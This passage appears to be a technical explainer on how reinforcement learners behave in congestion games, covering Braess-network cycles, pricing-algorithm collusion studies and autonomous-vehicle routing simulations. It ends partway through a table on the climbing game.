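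1. Let x be a link's load in some round and y its load at the social optimum. Give each agent a route from the optimum. An agent without regret pays, on average, no more than it would by always taking that route at the loads that actually occur.
2. Added up over all agents, the cost of those routes in one round is the sum over links of y(ax + b).
3. Because (y − x/2)² is never negative, xy is at most y² + x²/4. The sum is therefore at most the optimal cost plus a quarter of the actual cost.
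4. So the average cost is at most the optimum plus a quarter of the average cost, which makes it at most 4/3 of the optimum.

This argument holds even if the loads never settle. In 2008 Avrim Blum and co-authors named the worst ratio under no-regret play the price of total anarchy, and in large crowds it equals the ordinary price of anarchy. Roughgarden generalised the argument in 2009. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if the sum in the second step is at most λ times the optimal cost plus μ times the actual cost, and the bound is then λ/(1 − μ). Here λ is 1 and μ is 1/4. For finitely many agents with linear costs, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 give the known bound of 5/2.

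The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. *Taming the Exponential Action Set* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a learner for congestion games that sees the delay on each link it uses and keeps a weight for every link. The bound on its average regret shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so a bound ten times tighter takes a hundred times as many rounds. The bound on the shortfall in total reward also grows with the number of agents.

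Q-learning with a constant ε is not a no-regret method, but exploration alone adds little regret. If one of two roads is always slower by 0.3, an agent with ε = 0.1 takes it 5% of the time and has an average regret of 0.015. Stale estimates add more regret, because they can keep an agent on the wrong action for long stretches, and no theorem limits how much. If average regret per agent is r, the average cost in a large crowd with linear link costs is at most 4/3 of the optimum plus r. This formula holds for any learner, and an engineer can measure r in a simulator.

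Smooth Q-learning comes closer. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that its total regret stays bounded if the agent's reward includes a bonus for exploring. Without the bonus, average regret can reach T times the logarithm of the number of routes, which is 0.11 for three routes at T = 0.1.

An operator may not want agents without regret. On the Braess network, the best fixed route is always to cross. When half of a large crowd crosses, each agent on an outer route could save 0.25 by crossing too, so regret averages 0.125 over the whole crowd. No-regret learners would have to abandon the outer routes, which would raise the average travel time from 1.63 to 2. The average stays well below 2 on this network only when agents keep choosing routes that are slower for them.

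### When everyone reacts at once

Even a method that has no regret when its steps shrink can lose that property with a fixed step. The learners that Chotibut and colleagues studied use multiplicative weights: after each round, every agent multiplies its probability for a road by (1 − s) raised to the power of that road's cost, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here s is the step size. Let x be the share of traffic on the first of two roads with costs proportional to load, and b its share at equilibrium. The next share is

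x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b)))

The number a combines step size and demand. It is ln(1/(1 − s)) times the change in the cost gap between the roads when the whole population moves from one to the other.

Close to equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance from b by 1 − ab(1 − b). For two identical roads, b is 1/2. With a = 6 the factor is −0.5, so the traffic overshoots each time by half as much as before, and the swings die out. With a = 10 the factor is −1.5, so the swings grow. The equilibrium is stable only when a is below 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 for an even split, 9.5 for 70/30 and 22 for 90/10.

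Above the threshold, traffic on two identical roads repeats every two rounds. At a = 10, the first road carries 14.5% of the traffic in one round and 85.5% in the next. When the equilibrium split is uneven, Chotibut and colleagues proved that the system becomes chaotic if a is large enough, with cycles of every length and paths that keep coming close together and separating again. In all these cases, the average load on each road still equals the equilibrium load, but the average cost is 1 + V/(b(1 − b)) times the optimum, where V is the variance of x over time. On identical roads at a = 10, the average cost is 1.5 times the optimum.

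If each road's cost is half the number of drivers on it and the step s is 0.01, two identical roads become unstable at a demand of about 800. Halving the step doubles this threshold. Shrinking the step over time eventually helps, but with a step of 1/√t in round t and a demand of 10,000, a takes about 1.6 million rounds to fall below 8.

Softmax learners with finite steps have a similar limit. Suppose a large crowd chooses between two identical roads, each with a cost equal to its share of the traffic. If every agent updates both estimates in each round, as in the batch variant that Goll and colleagues describe, the same calculation shows that the even split is stable when α(1 + 1/(2T)) is below 2. At T = 0.1, α must be below a third, but at T = 0.01 it must be below about 0.04. Agents that hardly explore need much smaller steps because they react so sharply to small differences between their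 estimates.

Neither threshold applies exactly to plain ε-greedy Q-learners. They see only their own trips and explore at different moments, so their estimates differ and they may not switch together. They are most likely to switch together when many start with identical estimates or receive the same traffic report.

More exploration also makes learning more stable outside potential games. Hussain, Belardinelli and Paccagnan (2023), in *The impact of exploration on convergence and performance of multi-agent Q-learning dynamics*, proved that smooth Q-learning ends up in the neighbourhood of an equilibrium in any network game, and that the neighbourhood shrinks as exploration increases. A network game here is one in which each agent plays a separate two-player game with every neighbour and adds up the payoffs. Congestion games with linear delays are network games, since each other agent on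 a link adds a fixed amount to an agent's delay, but games with delays that rise faster than linearly generally are not. Hussain and colleagues also found that total payoff falls as exploration rises in a broad class of games. Pigou's roads are an exception, as the table of temperatures shows.

### How selfish Q-learners come to cooperate

The most informative results for ε-greedy learners come from the prisoner's dilemma. It shares the essential feature of the Braess network, an option that is never worse for the individual but leaves everyone worse off when all choose it. In *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010) used payoffs of 3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. The only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

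With γ = 0, ε = 0.1 and very small learning steps, two agents can go round a loop:

1. Both mostly cooperate, and their estimates for cooperation are drawn towards 2.85 (a little under 3, because the partner sometimes explores). In about one round in twenty an agent tries defection and usually gets 4, so its estimate for defection creeps upwards.
2. In one agent that estimate overtakes the estimate for cooperation, and the agent starts to defect. Its partner now gets 0 for cooperating. The partner uses that action in nearly every round, so its estimate drops fast and it soon defects too.
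3. Defection now pays only 1, and both agents' estimates for it fall quickly. They seldom try cooperation, so their estimates for it stay close to what it was worth when the other agent was still cooperating.
4. The estimate for defection sinks below this outdated figure and the agent goes back to cooperating. Once both have done so, cooperation really does pay 3 again.

On the actual path, one agent exploits the other for part of each loop, and the pattern never repeats exactly. In the run Wunder and colleagues report, the agents averaged rewards of about 2.75 and 2.45, against 1 at the Nash equilibrium. The reward for defecting is exactly 1 higher than for cooperating, whatever the partner does, so an agent's average regret in this game equals the share of rounds in which it cooperates. Two no-regret learners would therefore both end up with an average reward of 1.

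Some starting estimates lead to permanent defection instead. While both agents defect, each updates its estimate for defection 19 times as often as its estimate for cooperation, so the defection estimate normally falls faster. But an estimate hardly changes when it is close to its true value. According to the formula Wunder and colleagues derived, once both of an agent's estimates are below about 1.21, the defection estimate falls more slowly than the cooperation estimate and stays higher, so the agents never return to cooperating. High starting estimates make this less likely.

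Time spent in the cooperative phase is proportional to 1/ε, so agents that explore less cooperate for longer. The pair benefits from this, even though rare exploration is usually considered a defect in a learner and is one for each agent individually.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. The agents explore independently, but their errors are correlated because each one's reward depends on both choices. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), Banchio and Mantegazza's proof covers two agents that explore at the same moderate rate. They also showed that if an agent updates all its estimates at the same speed, the cycles disappear and it learns to avoid actions that are always worse for it. The smooth equation assumes this kind of updating, which explains why it predicts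 mostly defection where real Q-learners may cooperate.

The mechanism also suggests where to expect such cycles on roads. It cannot cause them on Pigou's network, because the wide road's travel time is always 1. An old estimate of it is therefore still correct, and drivers who prefer the narrow road have no reason to go back. On the Braess network, the outer routes get faster when others leave the shared links, so agents with an estimate from a less congested period can go back to them. The cycles that Carissimo and colleagues found there fit this account, as do those among pricing algorithms.

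### Whether the cooperation lasts

Wunder and colleagues let the learning steps become infinitely small while exploration continues. Economists have studied the reverse case, in which the steps keep a fixed size and exploration fades away. *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) derives a formula in which the learning rate and the payoffs together determine whether the agents learn to cooperate or defect. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) studies a class of competition games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, and concludes that only the Nash equilibrium survives in the long run. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, so a designer cannot safely predict either outcome from the size of ε alone.

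Xu and Zhao's agents can also take a very long time to reach equilibrium. In their simulations, this time grew faster than exponentially as the discount factor rose, because exploration kept undoing what the agents had learned and their progress resembled a random walk. The pair converged in a manageable time when at least one agent no longer explored unprofitable actions. At high discount factors, raising α first shortened the time to equilibrium, then lengthened it, then shortened it again. An operator with a fixed number of rounds may therefore see only behaviour that would eventually disappear.

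Agents that remember the previous round can also reach cooperation by punishing defectors. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, kept both α and ε constant, so that play never settled, and measured the share of time the agents spent in each pair of strategies. The main cooperative strategy was to cooperate after a round in which both agents had done the same, and to defect otherwise. They predicted the outcome by comparing the gap between an agent's estimates under this strategy with the gap under constant defection, since a wide gap is less likely to reverse by chance. This rule scored between 0.85 and 0.95 in classifying the simulations, where 1 is perfect. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) studied a single learner playing against itself with the same kind of memory. Cooperation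 became more common as α and ε got smaller, and it never appeared at ε = 0.2. A driver who sees only its own travel time cannot follow such a strategy, so these results apply to routers or vehicles that observe one another.

### Learners designed to converge

An engineer who needs convergence to an exact Nash equilibrium has to change the algorithm. *Convergent Learning Algorithms for Unknown Reward Games* (Chapman, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) combines Q-learning with new forms of ε-greedy choice for games in which agents must estimate rewards from noisy observations. Dong and colleagues proved that their link-based learner converges to an equilibrium almost exponentially fast if it starts nearby and every agent would lose by deviating. They also cite a gradient method that is guaranteed to converge from any starting point, but the bound on its convergence time grows with the fifth power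 of 1/error, so halving the error can take 32 times as many rounds.

Prediction is harder when the environment has multiple states, as when a driver decides afresh at every junction. Ordinary Q-learners all update after every step, so none is guaranteed a stable environment. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (2015) presents an algorithm that divides time into phases. During a phase, every agent keeps its policy fixed apart from random exploration, so each one faces a stable environment and Watkins and Dayan's conditions hold again. Between phases, agents may switch to a better policy. In the paper's simulations of a prisoner's dilemma with two states, the length of the phases mattered most.

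| Learner | Prediction | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth (softmax) Q-learning | Settles at a quantal response equilibrium, close to Nash when T is small | Potential game, fixed T, tiny steps, all estimates updated at the same speed |
| Plain softmax Q-learning | Same resting point, but may oscillate around it indefinitely | Oscillation shown for the prisoner's dilemma with T = 1 and γ above about 0.75 |
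| No-regret learners | Average cost at most 4/3 of the optimum; behaviour need not settle | Large crowd, linear costs, average regret close to zero |
| Multiplicative weights with a fixed step | Converges below a = 2/(b(1 − b)); cycles or chaos above it, at up to twice the optimal cost | Two roads with costs proportional to load, all agents updating together from the costs of both roads |
| ε-greedy Q-learning, constant ε | Nash equilibrium, or cycles with rewards above it, depending on the starting estimates | Prisoner's dilemma, very small α |
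| ε-greedy Q-learning, ε fading to zero | Disputed: Nash equilibrium only, or an outcome that depends on α and the payoffs | Prisoner's dilemma without memory, fixed α, possibly after a very long time |
| Q-learning in phases | Reaches an equilibrium | Phases long enough for accurate estimates, and a game in which one-at-a-time improvements can lead to equilibrium |

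## Running Q-learners on the Braess network and reading the result

In theory, ε-greedy learners that never stop exploring on a network like Braess's may either settle into all taking the cross link, with a travel time of 2 per trip, or keep cycling among routes with a lower average travel time. Carissimo and colleagues tested this with 100 learners, in a simulation small enough for an engineer to repeat before trying a larger one.

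### Setting up the run

1. Create 100 agents, each with one estimate for each of the three routes: up, down and cross. The agents see no states and do not look ahead, so the simple update rule applies.
2. Draw the starting estimates at random between 1 and 2, the lowest and highest possible costs.
3. In each round, let all agents choose at once with ε = 0.01. Work out the cost of each route from the number of agents on it, and let each agent update the estimate for the route it took.
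4. Keep α and ε constant for 100,000 rounds, and record the average cost and the number of agents on each route.
5. Do this 40 times, then change α and start again.
6. Repeat everything from the equilibrium, with starting estimates of 2 for crossing and 2.1 for each outer route, so that every agent begins by crossing.

These estimates are costs instead of rewards, so each agent prefers the route with the lowest one.

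Using two starting points guards against mistaking a low initial travel time for an effect of learning. With random estimates, about a third of the agents initially prefer each route, so the average travel time is 1.56 before any learning. If travel time is also low in runs that start at the equilibrium, the starting conditions cannot explain it. Carissimo and colleagues found a similar pattern from both starting points.

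Over 100,000 rounds, each agent makes about 1,000 random choices, or about 333 for each route. At α = 0.6, a single trip replaces 60% of the old estimate for a route. At α = 0.01, replacing 63% takes about 100 trips. If a slow learner takes a route only through random choices, it replaces most of its estimate for that route only about three times, so results for slow learners may change in a longer run.

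### How out-of-date estimates produce a cycle

In these runs the average cost creeps up towards 2, drops sharply towards 1.5 and then creeps up again. Carissimo and colleagues attribute this to delay. An agent refreshes only the estimate for the route it has just taken, so its other two estimates describe traffic from some earlier time. A worked example with α = 0.6 shows how this can move a whole population:

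1. Suppose 76 agents cross and 12 take each outer route. Crossing costs 1.76. One of the crossing agents last went up when only half the population crossed, so it remembers a cost of 1.75 and switches. Going up now costs 1.88. Its estimate rises to 1.83, and in the next round it goes back to crossing.
2. The switch would have paid if enough others had made it in the same round, because the outer routes get faster when fewer agents cross. For that, more agents have to leave the crossing route than are already on the outer routes. That means more than 24 in this case, but only more than two once 98 agents cross.
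3. Failed attempts bring the estimates for the outer routes closer to the truth. As the crossing route refills, many agents therefore come to hold estimates only just above the cost of crossing. All the agents that cross pay the same cost in the same round, so a small rise can make many of them switch together. Suppose 98 agents are crossing, at a cost of 1.98, and 50 of them leave, half in each direction. The outer routes now cost 1.74, so the agents that left stay there, and the average cost falls from 1.98 to 1.62.
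4. Crossing now costs only 1.48, but the agents that left still remember it as about 1.98. Each of them tries it at random once in 300 rounds on average. One such trip, at a cost of 1.49, brings the agent's estimate down to 1.69, and from then on it crosses.
5. At first, about one agent returns every six rounds. Each return adds 0.01 to the cost of crossing, and after several hundred rounds most agents are crossing again.

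The recovery is accidental. Agents leave the crossing route because their Q-values wrongly rank another route as faster, and switching saves time only because many agents make the same error at once.

Economists call a similar pattern in prices an Edgeworth cycle. Two firms undercut each other in small steps until neither makes a profit, then one raises its price sharply and the undercutting begins again. Such cycles are an equilibrium of the repeated game in some pricing models, whereas the Q-learners' cycles on the Braess network come from the learning process.

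### How the learning rate changes the cycle

With a learning rate of α = 0.7, Carissimo and colleagues saw short cycles with steep climbs towards the equilibrium. With α = 0.01, the cycles were long and had flat stretches close to the equilibrium. The cycles were shortest at about α = 0.6, and the average cost was lowest for α between 0.6 and 0.8, from both starting points. The researchers treat those exact values as specific to their settings and claim only that faster learning tends to lower the average cost.

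Slow learners probably stay near the equilibrium because their estimates vary by less than the difference between the routes. When every agent prefers crossing and ε is 0.01, the average travel time is 1.993 for crossing and 1.997 for an outer route, a gap of 0.004. Random choices make the travel time for crossing vary by about 0.008 from round to round. With α = 0.6, a learner's estimate varies by about 0.005 in response, so the learner often ranks the routes wrongly and switches to an outer route. With α = 0.01, the estimate varies by only about 0.0006, so the learner ranks the routes correctly and keeps crossing. Fast learners do better as a group partly because they make more of these ranking errors.

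A low learning rate also delays the return to crossing. In the example above, an agent with α = 0.01 would need about 67 exploratory trips, or 20,000 rounds, before it preferred crossing again, so a run of 100,000 rounds may contain only a few cycles.

To measure the period, Carissimo and colleagues counted how often the average cost fell sharply through its long-run mean. For α close to 0.01, this method gave periods that were much too short. They attributed this to measurement error, because the mean was far from the midpoint between the highs and lows. It is therefore worth checking an automated count against the curve.

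The gain does not depend on these exact settings. In their work on steering learners with recommendations, Carissimo and colleagues used α = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.8, and the average travel time again ended far below the equilibrium. Michailidis and colleagues ran 200 learners on a two-source version of the network for 10,000 rounds, with an exploration rate that decayed towards zero. When all the agents had the same learning rate, the total travel time ended between the optimum and the equilibrium. Decaying exploration can produce this result by stopping a cycle partway, since an agent that stops exploring while on an outer route may never find out that crossing has become fast.

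### Feedback about routes not taken

If out-of-date estimates cause the cycles, keeping the estimates current should end them. Carissimo and colleagues tested this by letting agents also learn the travel times of routes they had not taken, at a separate rate β. At β = 0 an agent learns only from its own trips, and at β = α it updates all three estimates equally fast.

As β rose, the average travel time rose and α made much less difference. When β approached α, the cycles could disappear, leaving the population at the bad equilibrium. When β = α, this is because an agent's three estimates are averages over the same rounds with the same weights. Crossing is at least as fast as an outer route in every round, so once the starting values have faded, the estimate for crossing is at least as good as the estimates for the outer routes.

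Carissimo and colleagues found, however, that an individual agent always does better by using feedback about other routes. A navigation app that publishes current travel times for every route could therefore slow all of its users down, even though each of them gains by using it.

### Exploration on Braess's network and on parallel roads

Because random choices alone lower the average cost on this network, each exploration rate needs its own baseline. If every agent prefers crossing, a share 1 − 2ε/3 of the population crosses at any moment:

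| Exploration rate ε | Average cost if every agent prefers crossing |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.99 |
| 0.05 | 1.97 |
| 0.2 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 1.56 |

An average of 1.88 is therefore not evidence of cooperation at ε = 0.2, but at ε = 0.01 it means that many agents have come to prefer the outer routes.

Carissimo's earlier *Counter-intuitive Effects of Q-learning Exploration in a Congestion Dilemma* (2024) varied the exploration rate ε for 100 learners on the Braess network. Carissimo and colleagues report that small constant rates produced cycles with lower costs than the equilibrium, and that ε = 0.01 gave the best result. Chance explains almost none of that gain, because the baseline at ε = 0.01 is 1.99. Rare exploration helps because, as in the prisoner's dilemma, agents take longer to discover that the selfish option gives a higher reward again.

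On parallel roads, small exploration rates had the opposite effect. In *Emergence of cooperation and a fair system optimum in road networks*, Levy, Klein and Ben-Elia (2018) simulated drivers learning from experience which routes to take on a simple network. Michailidis and colleagues report that total cost in this simulation varied with the exploration rate and that traffic converged to the inefficient equilibrium when the rate was small enough.

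A difference between the networks may explain this. At the optimum of the Braess network, every trip takes 1.5. When one of two parallel roads is faster, the optimum usually gives some drivers a longer trip than others, so a fair optimum requires them to take turns. *An agent-based model of the emergence of cooperation* (Klein, Levy and Ben-Elia, 2018) describes the two-driver case. Each driver always does better on the fast road, but their total time is lowest when one takes the slow road, and they can share the saving by alternating. A learner that keeps only an average for each road has no reason to take its turn on the slow one.

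Levy and colleagues found that traffic could stay at the optimum if drivers alternated often enough and were somewhat altruistic. The altruism makes their result weak evidence about selfish learners. Klein and colleagues make the same point about an earlier model by Levy and Ben-Elia, in which drivers switched routes if their last choice had increased the whole network's travel time. They call this a strong assumption that would be hard to maintain with human drivers. These simulated drivers are also not independent learners, because they respond to the delay they cause others.

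The value ε = 0.01 therefore comes from one network and one kind of learner. An engineer working on another network should test a range of rates and compare each with its own baseline.

### Whether selfish designers would keep the good settings

So far every agent has had the same α and ε, as if one operator had set them all. If each agent has its own designer, choosing the settings becomes a game between designers. Each designer sets a parameter once, and the agents then learn for 100,000 rounds. Each designer wants to minimise its own agent's average travel time. Carissimo and colleagues asked whether this game has an equilibrium in which every designer chooses the same setting.

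They gave 99 agents the same parameter and the remaining agent a different one, then compared that agent's average travel time with the population's. They varied α with ε fixed at 0.01, and ε with α fixed at 0.6:

| Setting of the other agents | Best reply for one agent |
|---|---|
| α = 0.6, close to the best for the group | α of about 0.01 |
| α below 0.05 | A high α, for example 0.5 |
| ε = 0.01, the best for the group | A larger ε |
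| High ε | A low ε |

No common value of α or ε was an equilibrium. When the others learn quickly, their route choices are erratic. A slow learner averages over many trips, and because crossing is never slower than the alternatives, it comes out best, so the slow learner keeps crossing while others periodically leave the route clear. When the others learn slowly, many of them stay on the outer routes long after crossing has become quick, which a fast learner finds out from a single trip.

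The best reply stayed much the same when the other agents had different learning rates, drawn from a range centred on 0.5. But as that range widened, fewer values of α gave the single agent a clear advantage, so a designer would have more trouble finding a good one.

Carissimo and colleagues infer that designers would end up with a mixture of high and low learning rates, and that this mixture would achieve little or no cooperation beyond the Nash equilibrium. The first claim holds at least when designers choose from a finite list of learning rates, because every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players randomise in the same way. The second claim is less certain, because they tested single deviations from uniform populations and did not compute the mixture or its average travel time.

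A simpler argument supports their conclusion. A designer who knows the costs doesn't have to choose α, because a program that always crosses is never slower than another agent in the same round. If every designer installed it, every trip would take 2. Designers could also use feedback about other routes, which is in each agent's interest and removes the cycles. The gain can therefore last only if the designers don't know the network well or aren't free to act on what they know.

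A single operator that controls the whole population could set α = 0.6 for every vehicle. If it controls only part of the traffic, outside drivers who always cross will take much of the benefit. For example, when half the population crosses, a driver who always crosses has a travel time of 1.5, while the average is 1.63.

Michailidis and colleagues found that faster learners had shorter trips on their version of the Braess network, which seems to contradict the advantage of slow learning. But they changed the learning rate of half the population rather than of a single agent, and their agents explored less and less over 10,000 rounds. In that setting, exploration may end before a slow learner's estimates have caught up. The best learning rate for an individual therefore depends on how long exploration lasts as well as on the other agents.

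Q-learners on the Braess network cannot do worse than its equilibrium, but on two identical roads the same kind of collective switching would raise the average travel time. The experiment therefore shows that selfish Q-learners can do better than equilibrium when the equilibrium is bad, but gives no reason to expect this when it is good.

### The same effect among pricing algorithms

Sellers face a similar conflict. Each gains by undercutting the others, but all earn less when everyone does. If sellers' learning algorithms fail to reach the equilibrium, the sellers gain and buyers pay more. The same failure on a road network benefits the travellers.

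*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies Q-learners that set prices in a simulated market. In the basic version, two firms choose among 15 prices at the same time, and each sees both prices from the previous round. Exploration fades to zero. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, prices typically settle somewhat below the level a monopolist would choose and well above the single-round equilibrium. The effect weakens with three or four firms but remains substantial.

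Calvano and colleagues also argued that the algorithms had learned to punish. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price for one round, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the earlier level. This matters for policy because, in their view, firms would soon discard algorithms that simply failed to maximise profit. Learners on the Braess network have no memory of what others did, so they cannot punish anyone, and their gain is a failure to optimise by Calvano and colleagues' standard.

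Other economists have traced the high prices to similar failures. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) studied short-sighted algorithms that also update their estimates for prices they did not charge. According to the summary in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), this extra updating drives prices down to the competitive level. Raising β on the Braess network makes the same change. Abada and Lambin (2023) changed how the algorithms explore, and Carissimo and colleagues report that the high prices disappeared when an exploring firm chose the equilibrium price instead of a random one.

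Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then tested the claim about punishment directly. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in a close copy of Calvano and colleagues' market, switched learning off and examined the fixed strategies:

- The high prices were real. On a scale from 0 at the equilibrium price to 1 at the monopoly price, the pairs averaged 0.67.
- After a forced price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But in 960 pairs it also lowered its price after a forced increase, although an increase does it no harm.
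- When algorithms from different pairs met, the average on the same scale fell from 0.67 to 0.13, so each algorithm's strategy depended on the particular partner it had trained with.
- A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. The best possible deviation, however, raised profit by 17.5% on average.

The prices therefore stay high because neither algorithm has found the profitable deviation. This is strong evidence against deterrence in that market, but the prices can still harm buyers. Separating the pairs might help only for a while. When Calvano and colleagues matched algorithms with new partners and let them keep learning, profits first fell sharply and then partly recovered.

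High prices do not require punishment in theory either. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning firms settle on prices above the competitive level once they stop experimenting, because they never learn what undercutting their rivals would earn. Real firms may not use Q-learning, since simpler methods perform better. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies one such method, in which firms first try random prices, then repeatedly fit a flawed model and charge the price that is optimal under it. If the firms' early prices are similar enough, they all end up charging more than the competitive price.

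Pricing researchers have also tested whether selfish designers would keep the settings that produce high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) let two designers choose α, ε and γ together, with ten values for each, and simulated all one million combinations 40 times. This game has a symmetric equilibrium at α = 0.12, ε = 0.278 and γ = 0.22, unlike the route-choice experiment, which varied one parameter at a time. At that equilibrium, prices are noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. Fading exploration, which Calvano and colleagues used, is not a best reply. Carissimo and colleagues therefore think steady high prices or regular cycles may be evidence that designers coordinated their settings.

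That inference is not reliable in every market. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) studies a game in which designers choose among pretrained strategies and set how fast those strategies keep learning. Some collusive choices are equilibria of that game. When designers could choose from more finely spaced learning rates between 0.3 and 0.7, one equilibrium mixture still produced a collusion score of about 40%. Whether competition between designers removes the gain or leaves much of it thus depends on which algorithms they can choose and how performance is counted.

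### A checklist for reading a cost curve

1. Draw the reference lines before looking at the results. For 100 agents on the Braess network with ε = 0.01, they are 1.50 for the optimum, 1.56 for random choice, 1.99 for a population that prefers crossing and 2.00 for everyone crossing. An average below 1.50 means that the program has an error.
2. Plot several single runs before averaging them. Forty runs that cycle out of step with one another can average to a flat line between the optimum and the equilibrium, which looks like convergence.
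3. Leave out the opening rounds, and repeat the test from the equilibrium. A random start begins near 1.56 and can make the learners look better than they are.
4. Average over many complete cycles, then double the length of the run. If the average moves noticeably, the first run was too short.
5. Plot the number of agents on each route beside the cost. The average is 1.62 when 48 agents cross and the rest split evenly between the outer routes, but also when 74 go up, 26 go down and nobody crosses.
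6. Measure regret by calculating what one agent would have paid by crossing in every round. If regret is high, the population is not at equilibrium.
7. Rerun the simulation with β = α. If the gain disappears, out-of-date estimates were responsible for it.
8. Give one agent a learning rate of 0.01 and compare its travel time with the average. If it does better, independent designers have a reason to abandon the common setting.
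9. If exploration faded during the run, switch it on again at the end. A cost that then climbs towards 2 was low only because the agents had stopped looking for faster routes.

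## Finding out whether incentives or learning caused a bad result

Slow traffic on the Braess network may only mean that the agents have reached its slow equilibrium. To isolate the harm caused by learning, a researcher needs a network whose best equilibrium is also its social optimum. Selfish agents have no reason to leave that outcome once they reach it, so if the population ends up with a worse outcome, the agents' incentives did not make it unavoidable.

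### Ten learning vehicles at one junction

Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated a network of this kind. Every day, 22 drivers make the same trip by one of two routes. Where the routes meet, drivers on the short one must give way to drivers on the longer one. If everyone takes the short route, nobody has to give way, and trips average 53.1 seconds. If everyone takes the longer route, trips average 65.9 seconds, but a driver who switched alone to the short route would have to wait for a gap in the traffic. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and the faster one is the social optimum. (One sentence in the paper calls the slower one the optimum by mistake, as the paper's own travel times show.) The price of anarchy is 65.9/53.1, or 1.24.

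Simulated human drivers first settled at one of the two equilibria. The researchers then replaced ten of the 22 drivers with learning programs, each rewarded only for keeping its own travel time short, while the other twelve drivers kept their routes. Training lasted 8,000 simulated days, or about 22 years, followed by 100 days of testing.

The Q-learners in this experiment used neural networks instead of tables. Each vehicle's inputs were its departure time and the number of earlier vehicles that had taken each route. Two of the other methods, IPPO and MAPPO, adjust the probability of each route in small steps. IPPO vehicles learn independently, while MAPPO vehicles share information during training.

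| Average trip for all 22 drivers, in seconds | Start at the good equilibrium | Start at the bad equilibrium | Start at the good one, human drivers also switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | 53.1 | 65.9 | – |
| MAPPO | 54.0 | 65.9 | 72.3 |
| IPPO | 57.4 | 65.9 | 70.1 |
| Independent Q-learning | 68.3 | 69.7 | 65.9 |

Starting from the good equilibrium, the Q-learners raised the average travel time to 1.29 times the optimum, which is worse than the worst equilibrium. At the end of training, the vehicles were still choosing each route about half the time. Each human driver lost about 34 hours over the whole run, or 15 seconds a trip.

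The learning vehicles also harmed themselves. When the human drivers started on the longer route, a learning vehicle only had to do the same. IPPO vehicles did so and averaged 69.9 seconds, while the Q-learners averaged 80.0. (The ten vehicles are slower than the other twelve even when all 22 take the same route, so each group needs its own baseline.)

IPPO, which trains each agent independently, came within 8% of the optimum on this network. But IPPO and MAPPO needed about 6,000 days to reach the good equilibrium, compared with about 1,000 to reach the bad one.

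All five methods that failed, including Q-learning, train on a memory of 1,600 past trips, and neither IPPO nor MAPPO does. Stale memories are a plausible cause, because old trips record the choices of vehicles that have since changed their behaviour, but they cannot be the only cause. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) also tested UCB on this network, a simple method that favours routes with a good record or few trials. With selfish rewards, UCB, deep Q-learning and even MAPPO, which has no such memory, all missed the optimum. All three came close once the reward included the delay a vehicle causes others.

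The ranking of methods does not carry over to other networks either. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), which describes the simulator used in these experiments, reports that independent Q-learning did best among selfish learners on part of the Ingolstadt road network.

### How many learners it takes, and what happens when people adapt

With a single learning vehicle, every algorithm that Psarou and colleagues tried quickly found the right route. When they added more learners, the first failures appeared at three to five, and independent Q-learning failed with four or more. They picked the vehicles at random but never two in a row, so the threshold might differ for a fleet that travels in a convoy.

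In another version, the twelve human drivers could also switch routes, each with a 10% chance. MAPPO's average travel time rose from 54.0 to 72.3 seconds, worse than either equilibrium, while Q-learning's fell slightly. IPPO and MAPPO still converged, but to a worse outcome. Under MAPPO, the learning vehicles averaged 65.6 seconds and the human drivers 78.0. These times would fit a fleet that has moved to the priority road and makes the human drivers wait.

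The switching rule is a crude model of people because the chance of switching does not depend on whether it saves time. Still, an operator who checked only whether the fleet's behaviour had settled would have approved it.

### Good choices that look bad while others explore

In a simplified junction with invented numbers, accurate learning can lead to the worse of two equilibria. Ten vehicles learn which route to take, and all the others stay on the short route. The short route takes 50 seconds, plus 4 seconds for each learner on the priority road. The priority road always takes 65 seconds.

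If all ten learners take the short route, each needs 50 seconds. If all ten take the priority road, each needs 65 seconds, and one that switched to the short route would need 50 + 9 × 4 = 86. Both outcomes are equilibria. The short route is faster for a learner as long as no more than three of the other nine are on the priority road.

At the start of training, the vehicles choose roughly at random, so on average 4.5 of the other nine are on the priority road. The short route then takes 68 seconds, and each vehicle correctly learns that the priority road is faster. Once all ten use the priority road, none can gain by switching. With eight learners instead of ten, the short route would average 64 seconds during the random phase, and all eight would learn to take it.

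Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, call a good outcome of this kind a shadowed equilibrium: an agent pays so heavily if its partner fails to play along that a safer action looks better. Their main example is the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier devised. Two agents always receive the same reward:

| | Column agent: first | Column agent: second | Column agent: third |
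|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent: first | 11 | −30 | 0 |
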